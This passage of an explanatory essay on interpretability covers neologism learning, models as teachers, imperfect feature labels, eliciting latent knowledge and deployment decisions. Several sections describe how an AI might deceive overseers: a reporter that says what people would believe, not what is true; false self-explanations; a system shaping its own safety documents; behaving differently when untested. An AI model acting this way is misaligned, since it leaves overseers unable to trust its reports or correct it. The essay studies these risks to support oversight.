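Dividing up the work also has a drawback, because each of the 50 people would know only 20 of the 1,000 concepts. There are 499,500 pairs of concepts, and at most 9,500 of them, about 2%, would fall within one person's 20. If a dangerous behaviour depended on two concepts together, the people who understood them would have to share what they knew, and they might have no reason to.

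A few experts would probably be the first people to learn a machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues think a new concept has to be just beyond what the learner already understands, which is why it made sense to try AlphaZero's chess ideas on world champions. Everyone else would have to trust the experts' accounts of those concepts, at least at first.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argue that an AI assistant able to teach people everything a model has learned might take far more computing power to train than the model itself. Training changes a network in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not the changes make sense to anyone. People learn through arguments and experiments they can follow, which may be a much less efficient way to acquire the same knowledge. The paper compares a future version of AlphaFold with a system that could also explain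 why each protein folds as it does. A company that waited until it understood its models could lose out to a competitor that didn't wait.

People do not have to rediscover what a model has learned, because they can examine the finished model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. Humanity might need tens of thousands of years to work out the rules by ordinary science, but perhaps only a few years to find the parts of the program that correspond to familiar things. Christiano and colleagues guess that the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it, but they have no general method for recognising it.

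### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words that people and models can share. A language model turns each word it receives into a list of numbers. To add a word, the researchers create a new list and adjust only that list until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. The new word can convey a human concept to the model or one of the model's concepts to people.

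The researchers tried the second use with a word for answers that Gemma rates as good. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good. In one test, the good answer was an effusive tiramisu recipe, and the bad one was a refusal to give a recipe.

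The researchers still had to work out from such examples what the word meant. But a new word at least discourages false confidence. If researchers call a neuron the "sentiment neuron", they may assume it matches the human idea of sentiment, whereas a made-up name would remind them to check.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short, flattering and wrong answers, and asked Gemma what each word meant. They then tested each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the training examples, and the descriptions moved them 83% of the way.

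One of the words stood for single-sentence answers, and when the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, it produced "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief", so Hewitt and colleagues call it a machine-only synonym. A description can therefore pass their test and still mislead everyone who reads it, because the test measures the description's effect on models. Only a test with human readers could show whether people understand it.

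Most of the concepts in this study were also ones people already had. One exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, but it was meant for controlling Gemma rather than for teaching people. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new word from written definitions of a concept, such as hallucination (a model making things up). People can then use the word to make a model hallucinate more or less. The method cannot work for a concept that nobody can define. So far, new words have mostly helped people control models with human concepts, and none of these studies tried to teach people a concept they lacked.

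### Models as teachers

A model might also teach people about itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that models do this in conversation, keeping track of what each person knows and finds confusing. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, introduce a new idea under a name such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. The player could also ask questions, whereas the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had only its moves to study.

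This would be hard to evaluate because each person's replies change the lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for some of the students. But the example of "lack" shows the risk, which is that a model might learn from an explanation that no person could follow.

The results since then are modest. *PatchLens* (2026) let people without technical training change what happens inside a model as it processes prompts they had written, but a comparison of what participants knew afterwards was inconclusive. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which 32 volunteers used descriptions of a model's changing behaviour to tell early samples of its text from late ones. Most of the descriptions based on autoencoder features helped, but several features were too subtle for people to spot easily in short passages.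 Of the descriptions a language model wrote without using features, only one made people more accurate. The volunteers had little time, so people might do much better with long practice.

Kim and colleagues concede that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. To make deception harder, they suggest that researchers could change parts of a model's internal activity while asking it to explain the effects, then compare its explanations with the changes. A deceptive model would then have to keep its false explanations consistent with every change. But researchers can catch an inconsistency only if they know roughly what the altered part does. If it represents an alien concept, they may not know which explanation to expect.

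### A label that fits 95% of cases

If people are closed to a concept, an explainer model can still give them a simplified description in familiar terms. Suppose it labels a feature "questions about medicines", and this label correctly predicts whether the feature is active in 95% of a million conversations. The label is wrong about the other 50,000. We can't tell from the score whether these errors are noise, caused by things like unusual spellings, or the cases that matter most, such as conversations in which the user has no way to check the model's answer.

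Even a useless label can score 95%. If the feature is active in only 50,000 of the million conversations, the label "never active" is correct for the other 950,000.

Researchers can read a random sample of the misses to see what they have in common. If 5,000 of the 50,000 misses are important, a sample of 200 will contain about 20 of them. If only 50 are important, the sample has less than a one-in-five chance of containing any. If the researchers cannot grasp the distinction the feature depends on, even the important misses may look like noise, however many they read. They could still sort the misses by what the model did next and look for harm.

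Some errors occur only because the labels are so short. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), for example, instructs the explainer model to write labels of two to six words. Longer descriptions might correct many of the errors, but they could not give readers a concept they are unable to form.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the weak form of explanatory optimism might mean people can explain most of the variation in a network's behaviour. This might not be enough because, as the label example shows, the unexplained part could be small and still include every dangerous case. They also say that the precision people need depends on their purpose. A 95% label may be fine for adjusting a chatbot's tone, but not for guaranteeing that a model will never help someone build a weapon. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), using interpretability to support credible claims that a model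 contains no dangerous mechanisms is still largely unsolved, even for public models.

An explainer model might give a complete account that is too long or too strange for anyone to follow. Comparing the account's predictions with the outputs of the model it explains would test what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. They also want explanatory faithfulness, which means that the account's steps match the model's steps as well. For example, one person might work out 15 × 12 by adding 15 × 10 and 15 × 2, and another by adding up twelve fifteens. Both get 180, but a description of one method would be wrong about the other.

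A computer could compare the steps of a long account with the network's activity at each layer, much as the program Lean checks a proof that nobody understands. People would then have a true account without understanding it. But the computer could not check whether the account's words mean what readers think they mean. The numbers could match at every layer even if the account described a step as "checking the facts" when the network was estimating what the reader would accept.

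### Does the model report what it knows or what people would believe?

Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Their main example is a vault that contains a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's defences and considers many plans. For each plan, a part called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show, and the system chooses plans whose forecasts look good to people. The plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might protect the diamond, while another might replace it with a perfect fake, and the camera would show a diamond in both cases. But to forecast the footage correctly, the predictor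 has to account for the swap, so it seems to have the information people need.

The researchers could train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases where people know the answer. The reporter might become a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's activity implies about the diamond, or a human simulator, which works out what a person who saw the footage would believe.

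| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in. | A diamond | It is there. | It is there. |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view. | An empty stand | It is gone. | It is gone. |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake. | A diamond | It is gone. | It is there. |

People can provide reliable training answers only for cases like the first two, and both reporters get those right. If people make mistakes, training may even favour the human simulator. Suppose they answer 100 of 10,000 training cases wrongly. The direct translator disagrees with them on those 100 cases, while a perfect human simulator repeats their mistakes and matches every training answer.

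Teaching the people more would help, because they could then label harder cases. But the reporter might learn to simulate these better-informed people, and it would still be wrong whenever they would be fooled. If people can learn any concept, further teaching can keep reducing the number of such cases, though this takes time and effort. If some concepts are closed to people, a thief or an AI system might exploit a physical effect that nobody could be taught to understand. A direct translator could still report that the diamond was gone, but people would not have the correct label they need to reward that answer.

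Another idea is to favor simpler reporters, on the grounds that a direct translator should be simpler than a human simulator. The translator needs something like a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people think. But the dictionary may grow as predictors become more capable, while human thinking stays about as complicated. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect that the human simulator could be the simpler of the two for a large enough predictor. If so, this remedy might fail for the most capable systems, where people need it most.

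The Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and describes how each main type of proposal could fail. One prizewinning idea starts with a thief who puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. The screen goes up faster in each new attempt, until it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The last two attempts are almost identical, but a human simulator changes its answer from "gone" to "there". Training could therefore penalise reporters that change their answers when the predictor's activity has barely changed. But a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, and then adding a "not" would be a small change that should reverse the answer.

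These objections do not show that the problem is unsolvable in practice. The Alignment Research Center looked for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejected any method that it could imagine failing, however unlikely the failure.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it in use for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, which is encouraging. But no ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate. It might learn to tell the truth or to say what a very well-informed person would believe.

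### What people can do with partial understanding

People often rely on things they do not understand. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years, although its mechanism is still not fully clear. Chess players also study computer moves that they cannot fully explain. In both cases people can check the results, because doctors can measure blood sugar and players can see who wins. Carter still thinks people must be able to interpret an AI system's discoveries to some degree before they can use them, and calls for systems designed to explain findings instead of making new ones.

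People can also predict what a system will do by testing it, even if they don't know why it does it. But tests are a poor way to rule out rare harm. If 3,000 independent tests produce no harmful action, people can be 95% confident that the system does harm less than about once in 1,000 actions. If the system acts a million times a day, it could still do harm nearly 1,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests. These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

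Checking the consequences of each action works best when harm shows up quickly and people can undo it. A bad chess move loses only one game, but a perfect fake diamond might stay in the vault for years before a jeweller examined it.

Another option is to ask a system only about things people already understand. Christiano and colleagues limit their questions to plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and avoid asking what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. If the answer is that the diamond is gone, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

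This seems to leave out a lot, because many fears about advanced AI concern deception. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share will differ on closer inspection. When people deceive someone, they usually say something they believe is false to mislead them. A model might have one pattern for statements that are probably false and another for statements that readers tend to accept, but no pattern for deception itself. Researchers looking for a deception feature could find nothing, or find one that responds to stories about liars, while the model kept writing falsehoods that people believed.

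People can ask about deception without assuming the model has the concept. A doctor can ask whether a bacterium will harm a patient, although the bacterium has no concept of harm. Similarly, researchers could ask whether a customer who reads a model's message will believe their money is still in their account, and whether it is. Both questions are about the customer and the money, not the model's intentions.

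Someone would still have to translate the answers from the model's internal terms, and Christiano and colleagues warn that in the worst case those terms might include nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. Finding the diamond is easy if a predictor records what is at every position in space, because a program can check every position in the room. It is much harder to say which physical facts would determine whether people still control a company or an army. So this approach probably works best for simple physical facts, while many of the outcomes people fear most are social or political.

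### Deciding whether to use a system nobody fully understands

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that whoever decides whether to deploy an AI system should write down what they do not understand about it. For each gap, they record how much they do understand and whether the decision depends on it. A manager may not need to know how a safety test works if only its result matters. But if the argument for safety relies on an assumption that the manager only partly understands, they have to learn more, justify relying on someone who does understand it, or treat the gap as a reason not to deploy the system.

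The 50,000 misses for the feature with the 95% label would be acceptable if the feature affected only the model's tone, but serious if the argument for safety depended on the label being complete.

Barrett and colleagues also want evidence that decision-makers understand what they claim to understand. Decision-makers should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. Possible tests include asking them to defend the argument without help from AI and to find the flaw in a plausible AI-written text. These precautions matter because AI systems increasingly write safety documents, and a document may be coherent even though nobody understands the system. A system might also influence the documents about its own safety. Like the human simulator's answers, those documents might contain whatever people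 would accept.

They tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional robot company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The team could not justify deploying the agent as first planned, so it narrowed the agent's role, added controls and changed the decision to whether the company should pay for more controls and evidence. The method can therefore change a decision, at least in a role-play. But the team did not test the decision-maker's understanding, so nobody yet knows how well those tests work.

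Barrett and colleagues suggest that an inability to understand very advanced AI "may itself be a useful thing to understand", although they do not turn this into a rule. If people cannot understand a system, they cannot rule out danger by inspecting it, so any confidence in its safety must come from tests and outside controls. If those are too weak for the intended use, people should not deploy the system. However, the inability to understand a system is not good evidence that it is dangerous. People do not fully understand the diabetes drug metformin either, and a rule that required full understanding would have kept it off the market.

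The closure and learnability views imply different next steps. If people can learn the missing concepts, a company could delay deployment and pay for more teaching. If people can never learn them, a delay would gain nothing, and the company should limit the system to tasks whose results people can check, or build one that stays within Michie's human window. Nobody can yet tell which case applies, so the company could decide in advance how long to keep trying to teach the concepts. Without a deadline, it might put off the decision forever, or launch the system and promise to understand it later.
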